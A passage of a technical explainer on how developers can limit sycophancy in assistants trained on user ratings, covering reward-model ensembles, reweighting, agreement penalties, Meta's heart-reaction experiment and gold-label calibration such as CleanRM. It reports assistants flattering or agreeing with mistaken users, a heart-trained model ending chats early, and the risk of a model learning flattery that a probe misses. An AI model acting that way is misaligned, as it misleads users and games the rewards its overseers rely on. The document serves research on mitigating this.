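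Suppose three reward models score an agreeing response 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and a correction 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The agreeing response has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of each set of scores from its average gives 0.31 for the agreeing response and 0.42 for the correction, so the correction ranks higher.

But if all three models learned from the same filtered data that agreement is worth about 0.28, they might score the agreeing response 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79 and the correction 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The models now hardly disagree, so the penalty doesn't change which response scores higher. Ensembles catch mistakes that differ between their members, but a pattern throughout the dataset gives every member the same mistake. Training some members on data that includes the removed conversations would restore the disagreement, but it would also bring back the ratings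 that the developer distrusted.

Each additional model also adds to the computing needed to score every response, and the penalty can lower the scores of good answers on unusual subjects along with bad ones. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) lists ensembles among several useful methods for improving generalisation, but argues that all of them remain limited as long as each response has only one overall label.

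### The removed conversations as a test set

The developer can still use the filtered-out conversations to test the reward model, provided they stay out of training. Their ratings are suspect, so the test needs gold labels on whether the user was right. For each conversation, the developer writes or generates one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, scores both with the reward model, and counts how often the agreeing response scores higher. The test should also include conversations in which the user is right.

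A few hundred labels are enough for a first answer. If the reward model prefers agreement on 57% of 400 false beliefs, the preference is probably real, because the margin of error is about 5 points. With 100 false beliefs, the margin would be about 10 points and the same result would be inconclusive. The test covers only what the detector caught, and a developer who keeps adjusting the reward model until it passes will need fresh conversations to learn anything more.

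In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and ask a trusted judge to decide only those. The developer could use this method to make good use of limited labels, comparing a reward model trained on the unfiltered feedback with one trained on the filtered feedback. This would show which scores the filter changed, but not the mistakes that both models make.

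This leaves the conversations that nobody can give a gold label. Clymer and colleagues propose predicting the reward model's behaviour on these from similar cases that people can check. A developer could leave all false factual beliefs out of the training data, measure how the reward model scores them, and use the result as a rough forecast for moral and personal claims. The forecast may well be too optimistic, because language models are trained on far more text about which facts are true than about who was right in a particular argument.

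## How much should user ratings count?

A filter gives each rating full influence or none, while reweighting can also give it partial influence. A developer can reweight single ratings or a whole reward signal, or instead subtract a penalty from the final reward when a response agrees with a mistaken user. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which gives detailed results on weighting a whole signal, even a small weight on users' approval had side effects. Penalties and weights on single ratings are more precise, but both require the developer to recognise unwarranted agreement.

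### Weights on single ratings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 100 preference pairs in which the user made a false claim, and that in each pair one response agreed with the user and the other corrected them. Raters chose the agreeing response 62 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns a gap of ln(62/38), or 0.49, in favour of agreement. The developer now multiplies the loss on each of those 62 pairs by a weight w and leaves the other 38 alone. Training on the weighted pairs gives

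gap = ln(62w / 38),

which is zero when w is 38/62, or about 0.61.

A topic filter could not do this, because it would leave the remaining ratings divided in roughly the same proportions. Weighting also loses little data, since the weighted pairs carry about as much information as 94 unweighted ones by the standard formula for effective sample size. Pairs with two agreeing responses or two corrections can keep their full weight, because in the idealised theory of Shapira and colleagues they don't contribute to the gap.

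A target gap of zero is reassuring only if the model rarely agreed with false claims before training. At zero, the reward model scores a correction and an endorsement of the false claim equally, so training leaves the rate of agreement unchanged. The table continues the invented example at an optimisation pressure of 4, for one model that starts by agreeing with 20% of false claims and another that starts at 80%.

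| Gap in favour of agreement | Weight on agreeing wins | Agreement after training, from 20% | Agreement after training, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (unweighted) | 1 | 64% | 97% |
| 0 | 0.61 | 20% | 80% |
| −0.25 | 0.48 | 8% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 3% | 35% |
| −1 | 0.23 | 0.5% | 7% |

The ratings don't determine which row is right. For a false factual claim, there is a good case for going well below zero, because raters' approval is poor evidence about the facts. The case is much weaker for a disputed moral question. If 62 of 100 people think the user was right to be angry, they may be correct, and a weight of 0.61 would cancel their majority.

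The weight also has to depend on whether the user was right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise. If the developer applied the same 0.61 to valid claims, where agreeing responses won 57% of the time in the earlier worked case, the reward gap would fall from 0.28 to about −0.21. The reward model would then score needless corrections above warranted agreement. So the developer needs to judge, for each pair, whether the user's claim was false and which response endorsed it.

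Thumbs and hearts rate one response at a time instead of comparing two, but a developer can weight them in a similar way. A classifier that predicts hearts learns the odds of a heart for each kind of response. Multiplying the loss on the hearts for one kind of response by w multiplies the learned odds for that kind by w. Meta's oversampling of hearts was equivalent to a weight of roughly 110 on every heart. To reduce a tilt toward agreement, a developer has to give hearts on unwarranted agreement a lower weight than other hearts.

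Training on single ratings loses some information. To measure the loss, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public helpfulness data, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels picked the preferred response only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the difference became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Thumbs ratings from real users would probably give worse results, because users choose what to rate, whereas crowdworkers judged every pair in the Anthropic data.

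### Meta's heart reactions

Changing the weight of a whole reward signal is simpler, since nobody has to inspect individual ratings. Meta tried three weights for the signal it learned from heart reactions. It chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

Han and colleagues tested the heart classifier, which they call P[Love], on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. They also took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, and averaged P[Love]'s scores for each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests.

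But P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The responses it scored highly were often empathetic, emotionally rich farewells. A model can therefore predict approval almost perfectly and still be poor at judging whether an answer is true.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

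| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts is solid at a weight of 0.3 but less certain at 0.1. Hearts are so rare that a million prompts produce only about 1,000 at weight 0. Based on the team's confidence intervals, the true increase could be from 1% to 19% at 0.1 and from 19% to 37% at 0.3.

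Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only differences between scores matter. If the helpfulness model's scores fit the Bradley-Terry model, drops of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the original version's answers in about 52% and 56% of comparisons. The first loss is hardly noticeable, but the second is as large as the strongest effect of any single quality on raters' choices in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues.

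Part of the loss may have nothing to do with what users like. Adding P[Love] at a weight of 0.1 cuts the share of training devoted to helpfulness from 70% to 64%, and a weight of 0.3 cuts it to 54%. Han and colleagues found that the heart and helpfulness scores were positively correlated, and they attribute the trade-off to a fixed amount of optimisation. OpenAI said that new signals weakened the primary one in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, which could be the same effect. A developer who adds a user signal can avoid some of this by training for longer or by raising the other weights in proportion, though raising them also reduces the user signal's share.

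Training on hearts conflicted more directly with safety, because P[Love] scored valid refusals too low. Filtering barely helped, and the separate safety signal only partly corrected the problem. On the safety test, both versions trained on hearts gave unsafe responses about 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points more often than the original version. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version with a weight of 0.3 developed an odd habit of ending conversations too early with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and it repeated its farewells when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and became more cheerful in tone. The length of their responses hardly changed, and the team had checked beforehand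 that P[Love] did not simply reward length.

Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit these effects, but they also propose that, instead of adding the scores, developers could count P[Love] only for responses that already have a high helpfulness score. In the earlier business-plan example, praise for the flawed plan won when the user signal had a weight of 0.3. If responses first needed a helpfulness score of 0.5, the praise, which scored 0.4, would lose at any user weight. Developers could then use users' ratings to choose among good answers, although this works only if the helpfulness model detects the flaw in the plan.

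The experiment doesn't show how much sycophancy a given weight causes, because Han and colleagues report no test of whether the three versions agreed with mistaken users. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth is often appropriate and agreement is hard to grade.

### Setting the weight

A developer who wanted to limit sycophancy could measure the gap between agreeing and correcting responses for each signal, on prompts where the user is wrong. If all the signals score the same prompts, the combined reward favours correction as long as

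user weight < other signals' weight × their lead for corrections / user signal's lead for agreement.

In an invented example, the user signal favours agreement by 0.49, and a primary signal with a weight of 0.7 favours corrections by 0.2. The user weight then has to stay below about 0.29 for the combined score to favour corrections. This calculation uses average scores, so it is reliable only at low optimisation pressure. It also doesn't apply directly to Meta's design, in which each reward model scored its own set of prompts. If P[Love] favoured agreement on one of its prompts, no other signal would offset it.

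Lowering the weight of a signal weakens everything the model learns from it. OpenAI considers thumbs ratings useful in many cases because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who halves the weight of thumbs ratings to reduce flattery also halves the influence of users who reported a broken answer. A possible compromise is to train separate models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and give the second more weight. Some users press thumbs down because the assistant contradicted them, so the second model would need its own test for a bias toward agreeing with users.

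### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The other approach changes the finished reward and leaves the ratings and weights alone. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty λ, described earlier, to subtract from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. They prove that training with this penalty produces the unique assistant that is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, while agreeing with the false belief no more often than the starting model did. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the two assistants' response probabilities.

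The proof works because the penalty is the same for every agreeing response. It lowers their total probability but doesn't change how they rank against one another, and the ranking among corrections doesn't change either. The assistant therefore keeps what it learned from the ratings about tone, layout and level of detail.

The penalty depends on the pressure as well as the gap. In the earlier invented example, where one agreeing response in ten was unusually charming, the penalty is zero at a pressure of 0.5 but has to be 0.86 at a pressure of 2. A developer who calculates the penalty early in training and then keeps training would end up with a penalty that is too small.

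The penalty also controls only how often the assistant agrees with false beliefs, not how appealing that agreement is. At a pressure of 2, it holds agreement at the starting rate of 20%, but training raises the charming share of agreeing responses from 10% to about 98%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others, so a developer would want to check the rate by subject. The starting rate may also be too high. In the example with a gap of 0.49 and a pressure of 4, a penalty of 0.49 keeps agreement at 20%, and reducing it to 5% would take a penalty of about 0.88.

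Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector of agreement, and say the more important question is whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. They cite no experiment that answers this question.

### A penalty tested on poems

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did test a penalty, though on a narrow task. They trained a probe on the internal activity of a reward model to recognise sycophantic responses, and subtracted its score from the reward:

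new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score.

They trained and tested the probe on about 400 examples. When the examples were all questions of opinion, the probe learned to treat all agreement as sycophantic, so it would have penalised the assistant for agreeing that the Earth is round. They fixed this by adding film reviews whose tone the user had described correctly or incorrectly, and labelled a response sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. The final probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

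Papadatos and Freedman then had a language model write 32 comments on each of a set of poems, and set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much among those comments as the original reward did. The reward therefore still had more influence than the penalty on which comment scored highest. Unlike the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, this one is not based on how much training would increase agreement.

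In the main test, the model commented on 300 poems under three conditions: the user gave no opinion, said they really liked the poem, or said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged how often each stated opinion made the comment more positive than the one written when the user gave no opinion. The positivity gap is the difference between these two rates. It is near zero if the user's opinion has no effect on the comments and 100 points if the comments always match it. Starling-LM, an open model the team tested separately, had a gap of 63 points.

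Papadatos and Freedman used UltraRM, a public reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, to select the best of up to 32 comments. As they selected from more comments, the positivity gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty. They also tried Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences. On 100 poems, selecting with its original reward already reduced the gap, and the penalty reduced it faster. They suggest that the two reward models may have behaved differently because synthetic preferences lack the human bias or because Starling-RM was too small to learn it.

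The results show that a reward model's internal activity contains a usable signal of sycophancy, and that a modest penalty can reverse a trend the ratings would otherwise produce. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the probe's training data included comments on poems much like those in the test. A user's taste in poetry also isn't false, and an assistant that adapts its comments to a reader who disliked a poem may be doing nothing wrong. GPT-4's verdicts were noisy too. In a trial on 20 poems, they changed 17.5% of the time when the order of the comments was reversed, so the team collected each verdict in both orders and averaged the two.

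Two other gaps matter more to a developer. The first is that the team did not measure whether the comments became less useful, and left the trade-off between control and performance for later research. The second is that best-of-N selection only chooses among a fixed model's responses. Reinforcement learning changes the model in response to the penalty, so the model could learn to write flattery that the probe doesn't detect.

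### When the detector is wrong

In the running example, the gap is 0.49, the pressure is 4 and the model starts by agreeing with 20% of false claims. Without a penalty, agreement rises to 64%. With a penalty of 0.49 and a perfect detector, it stays at 20%. If the detector misses a random one in five of the initial agreeing responses, agreement rises to 36%, and the detector then misses nearly two thirds of the model's agreeing responses.

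Raising the penalty helps only a little. Agreement falls to 28% at a penalty of 1, and no penalty can bring it below 26%, because it doesn't apply to responses the detector misses. An imperfect detector is still much better than none, but its misses would probably not be random, because training favours whatever kinds of endorsement it fails to detect.

The penalty also does harm when the detector wrongly treats a true belief as false. Suppose the assistant agreed with such a belief 80% of the time before training, and the ratings favour agreement by 0.28. Training without the penalty raises agreement to 92%, but a penalty of 0.49 lowers it to about 63%, so the assistant disputes a correct claim in more than a third of its responses.

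These errors affect example weights too, but differently. In the simple case with one gap, weighting the agreeing wins by e^(−λ) has the same effect on the reward model as subtracting λ from every agreeing response, so the weight of 0.61 matches the penalty of 0.49. With weights, however, the developer runs the detector once, on a fixed set of ratings, and people can check a sample of its decisions before training begins. A penalty requires running the detector on every new response during training, including kinds that didn't exist when the developer tested it. But the penalty can grow with the pressure, whereas weights that bring the average gap to zero may still leave a few charming endorsements with very high scores. A developer could reasonably use both.

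### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI used a penalty of this general kind to train GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages designed to resemble real traffic and elicit a bad response, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

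These are large improvements, and the figures from real traffic are more persuasive than those from the fixed test. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the new signal's effect. In describing the method, OpenAI doesn't give the signal's weight or explain how the score separates warranted agreement from sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If so, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to produce responses the grader favors.

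User preferences also affect which GPT-5 model answers a message. A router sends each message to either the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more agreeable of the two models, the router could send it more messages even if neither model changed. The correctness signal should limit this on questions with checkable answers.

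The company's newer disclosures concern data more than rewards. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the EU's AI Act, states that interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex may be used for training, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It doesn't distinguish conversations from ratings. The exclusions it describes concern personal information, illegal content, copyright, quality and safety, but not agreement.

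Anthropic also says that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from feedback or bug reports. Its earlier *Model Training Notice* listed conversations that users submit as feedback as a source of training data, separately from those of users who had opted in to training. Since September 2025, the company has been able to train on users' conversations unless they opt out. Even if they do, it may still process conversations that people report through its feedback tools, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of that model's training summary, criticises the summary for not listing the services that Anthropic used to collect user data.

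None of this shows how much a thumbs-up counts. In an account of its work on user wellbeing, Anthropic says that it generally decides which responses to reward based on feedback from real people about how Claude should act and on data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's ideal character. "Real people" could mean users, paid annotators or both. Meta's paper is much more specific because it gives the weights and the results for each.

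To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic has added training data aimed at the conversations where it was most common. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It studied the situations in which Claude was most likely to give in, then used synthetic examples based on them to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. The two versions probably differ in other respects, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement.

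## Can a few expert labels correct many lay ratings?

Reweighting and penalties both depend on someone recognising mistaken approval. Calibration can reduce the expert work this takes by using a small set of gold labels to correct the remaining ratings. It works well when lay ratings carry a lot of information about whether an answer is right, but approval often carries little. If users approve of agreeable mistakes as readily as correct answers, calibration cannot use their ratings to tell the two apart.

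### The steps

The developer draws a random sample of rated responses and gets a gold label for each one. The sample should be random because error rates measured only on complaints, for example, would not hold for other ratings. The developer then counts how often users approved of the correct answers and of the wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong but agreeable ones, and that there are no other kinds of answer. If θ is the share of answers that are correct, then

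approval rate = 0.8 × θ + 0.6 × (1 − θ).

An observed approval rate of 72% implies that θ is 0.6, meaning that only 60% of the answers are correct. A developer who treated approval as accuracy would have put it at 72%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same equation for cheap labels from a language model instead of users.

The equation corrects the average, but a single rating is still weak evidence that an answer is right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, users approve 48 of the 60 correct ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. So a thumbs-up raises the chance that an answer is correct from 60% to only 67% (48 of 72), and a thumbs-down lowers it to 43% (12 of 28).

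The developer can use the measured error rates to correct the averages, the labels or the training loss. Correcting an average is enough for comparing two versions of an assistant. One way to correct the labels is to replace each thumbs-up with 0.67 and each thumbs-down with 0.43, but this does little for a reward model. Correct answers would then have an average label of 0.62 and wrong ones 0.57, a smaller gap than between the raw approval rates. Correcting the loss can work better, as the CleanRM method shows.

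### Do lay raters miss errors that experts see?

The 20-point gap in the example is invented, but several studies have found lay ratings that barely separate good answers from bad ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from a Reddit forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, with ChatGPT first on accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and almost equally. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

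The panel was small, and the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Afolabi and colleagues describe the groups as generally aligned, so this is evidence that laypeople distinguish good answers from bad ones less sharply than physicians do, not that they prefer bad answers.

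Other comparisons also suggest that lay ratings can miss differences in quality. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated AI answers of low accuracy about as highly as doctors' answers. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested answers for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants felt no more able to act on answers that experts had judged perfect than on imperfect ones.

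The closest evidence on agreement itself comes from a study of emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in its default manner, as a close friend and as a therapist. They measured whether each reply endorsed the user's account, for example by agreeing with their explanation of events or their judgement of someone else. Replies as a friend endorsed the user's account more than the default replies did and offered fewer alternative interpretations, and replies as a therapist did the reverse.

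Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of these replies. For comparison, 94 American adults each read one post with its three replies, coded the same behaviours and rated how helpful each reply was. A majority vote of about three lay raters found 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both annotators agreed that endorsement was absent, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time. Average helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, so the ratings barely reflected how much the replies differed in endorsement. The lay raters were reading about strangers' problems, and people in the middle of a quarrel might notice endorsement less or more often.

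Tone is one reason lay raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer cautiously or assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google where needed. The researchers then checked a subset themselves.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
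|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers also gave assertive responses higher scores for quality (correlation 0.68). The researchers knew their own hypothesis when they checked the facts, which is a weakness, although the gap between the two groups' error counts is large. They also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

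An assertive tone misleads partly because it is a poor sign of how certain the model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a response sounded and the model's internal certainty.

In *But it sounded confident*, however, laypeople often recognised inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot. The study varied whether the advice was accurate and whether it was worded confidently or tentatively. Accuracy had the strongest effect on participants' trust. Wording mattered little, perhaps because participants tended to see the chatbot as confident either way. Lay raters' error rates evidently depend on the subject and the task, so a developer can't rely on rates from another study.

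### How much do cheap ratings add?

A developer with expert labels could also ignore the user ratings and average the expert labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It averages the user ratings over the whole dataset and subtracts their average error on the sample that experts labeled. Suppose that in a sample of 200 answers, users approved 144 and experts judged 120 correct. The ratings overstate accuracy by 12 percentage points, so an overall approval rate of 72% becomes an estimate of 60%. The estimate is right on average however biased the users are, as long as the expert labels are right and the sample is random.

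But it can be less precise than the gold labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version, PPI++, which adjusts the weight given to the cheap labels. The table gives margins of error, calculated with the standard formulas, for 200 gold labels and a practically unlimited number of user ratings when 60% of answers are correct. The second column is the running example, and the third is an invented case with much more discerning users.

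| Method | Users approve 80% of correct and 60% of wrong answers | Users approve 95% of correct and 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Solving the approval-rate equation | ±30 points | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.1 points | ±3.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.6 points | ±3.5 points |

With discerning users, the ratings make 200 gold labels as informative as about 740, but in the running example, an unlimited number of thumbs ratings adds only as much information as ten more gold labels. Solving the equation does worst because it divides by the gap between 80% and 60%, which magnifies every error in the two measured rates. A developer who only wants to know how often an assistant is right may therefore do better to spend the money on expert labels and not use the thumbs ratings.

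Calibration also corrects ratings only toward the labels the developer treats as true. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies a version of the method to about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots, treating GPT-5.2's labels as the ones to correct and people's votes as the truth. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of the votes. If voters lean toward agreement, as the audit of Chatbot Arena found, calibrating a model against their votes would reproduce that lean.

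### CleanRM

A reward model has to score each response rather than estimate an average, so it still needs the many lay ratings. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few gold labels to correct the reward model's training loss. The method suits product data because it handles yes/no signals on single responses, such as likes.

Ordinary training treats every rating as true. In the running example, a wrong answer receives a thumbs-up 60% of the time, so the reward model minimizes its loss by scoring wrong answers 0.6. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that the expected loss on the ratings equals the loss on the true labels plus a term that grows with the probability that a rating is wrong. When that probability is more than half, the wrong label outweighs the true one, and a large enough model learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences.

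They describe the mistakes with two rates for each response. The first, μ, is the chance that a good response gets a negative rating, and the second, ν, is the chance that a bad one gets a positive rating. In the running example, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.6. A rating (1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for a thumbs-down) then becomes

corrected rating = (rating − ν) / (1 − μ − ν),

which is 2 for a thumbs-up and −3 for a thumbs-down. These numbers look odd for a single response, but they average out correctly. Right answers, approved 80% of the time, average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.

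Most earlier methods use the same error rates for the whole dataset, which can produce badly wrong corrections. Suppose the 60% approval rate for wrong answers is an average of 50% on two thirds of the material, such as code that users can run, and 80% on the rest, such as advice about a quarrel. The same correction then gives the wrong advice an average of 1, as if all of it were right, and the wrong code −0.5. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the rates separately for each response. They contrast a request to move a meeting to 10 AM, where a reply that says 2 PM is plainly wrong, with a choice between practical help and reassurance, where raters differ.

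The gold labels are needed because these rates can't be determined from the ratings alone. A small network estimates μ and ν from each prompt and response, and the formula above uses them to correct the ratings. Pan and colleagues then compare the corrected ratings with the gold labels using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance needed to move one collection of points onto another. A rated response is farther from a gold-labelled one if their labels differ or if the language model represents their text differently. Training adjusts the network to reduce the Wasserstein distance. If the comparison used only labels, the overall share of good responses could match even when the corrections were applied to the wrong responses.

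Finally, they train the reward model with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the loss when the true label is good and ℓ₀ the loss when it is bad, the example's rates give

loss for a thumbs-up = 2ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ and loss for a thumbs-down = 4ℓ₀ − 3ℓ₁.

Averaged over many ratings, a right answer contributes exactly ℓ₁ and a wrong one exactly ℓ₀, so the reward model trains as if the labels were clean. Pan and colleagues prove this for any rates that add up to less than 1, provided the estimates of those rates are correct.

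### What CleanRM achieved

The team tested the method on three public datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They turned the original scores into yes/no labels and set aside 5% of the training examples as gold. In the rest, they flipped some labels, with the probability of each flip based on another reward model's predictions. They left the test data clean. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

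| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM (best without gold labels) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (best rival with gold labels) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM, one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² among 21 methods on all three datasets, but several other methods had lower average absolute error on each. SelectiveRM came close to TrainRef without using any gold labels, so much of the improvement over ordinary training did not depend on them. The version with one error rate used the same value for μ and ν, so its poor results may come partly from treating the two kinds of mistake as equally common.

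The gold sample could be smaller still. R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback with an error rate of 20% and only a fifth of the gold labels, about 1% of the original training data. The team also trained two assistants with reward models fitted to the PKU-SafeRLHF data. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.665 after ordinary reward training, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. The three methods ranked in the same order for the Llama model.

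These results support using the method against the kind of errors the team simulated. The team didn't use real users' ratings, flip labels in a way that imitated a preference for agreement, or test the assistants for sycophancy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which introduces SelectiveRM, warns that estimating error rates can be brittle for reward models, whose inputs are long and varied.

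The condition that μ and ν add up to less than 1 means that users approve good responses more often than bad ones. It also matters more for sycophancy than for carelessness. If users approved 75% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, a thumbs-up would count as 5 and a thumbs-down as −15, so a small error in the estimated rates would swamp the signal. If they approved both equally, the formula would divide by zero. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated replies that approved of someone in the wrong above replies that disapproved, which breaks the condition. More ratings don't help in such cases, and the developer has to rely on gold labels alone or a separate score for accuracy.

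### Can raters check one another?

A method published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 estimates raters' reliability without any gold labels. It first guesses the true answer to each item from the majority of raters, then estimates how often each rater departs from those guesses. It next revises the guesses by giving reliable raters more influence, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method needs several raters per item, but a chatbot's answer to a private question usually has one reader, so a developer would have to show conversations to other people to use it.

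The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label, and a shared preference for agreement violates this. In the running example, a majority of three raters would approve 90% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, while a majority of 101 would approve nearly all answers of both kinds. Dawid and Skene's method could still find two groups of answers, one with 80% approval and one with 60%, but it couldn't establish that they differ in accuracy. If raters like flattering errors better than blunt corrections, the method will label the errors as true and the honest raters as unreliable.

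Random mistakes do much less damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and the predicted trend still held, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that the noise averages out over more comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. A consistent preference for agreement doesn't average out, because each new rating repeats it.

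### How good are the gold labels?

Calibration passes the experts' errors on to everything it corrects. If the experts in the running example also accepted a quarter of the wrong but agreeable answers, they would judge 70% of the answers correct instead of 60%, and every corrected figure would move toward 70%. Adding more experts with the same habit would not prevent this.

Experts also disagree with one another, and most on endorsement, which is the question that matters here. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the two trained annotators agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). On endorsement, their kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The average of the lay raters matched the average of the annotators about as well, at 0.41. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so this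 comparison slightly favours the lay raters, but it still weakens any claim that two experts supply the truth about endorsement. Both annotators also came from the same programme, so an outlook they had learned there would not show up as disagreement. The physicians who rated medical answers for Afolabi and colleagues also agreed only moderately.

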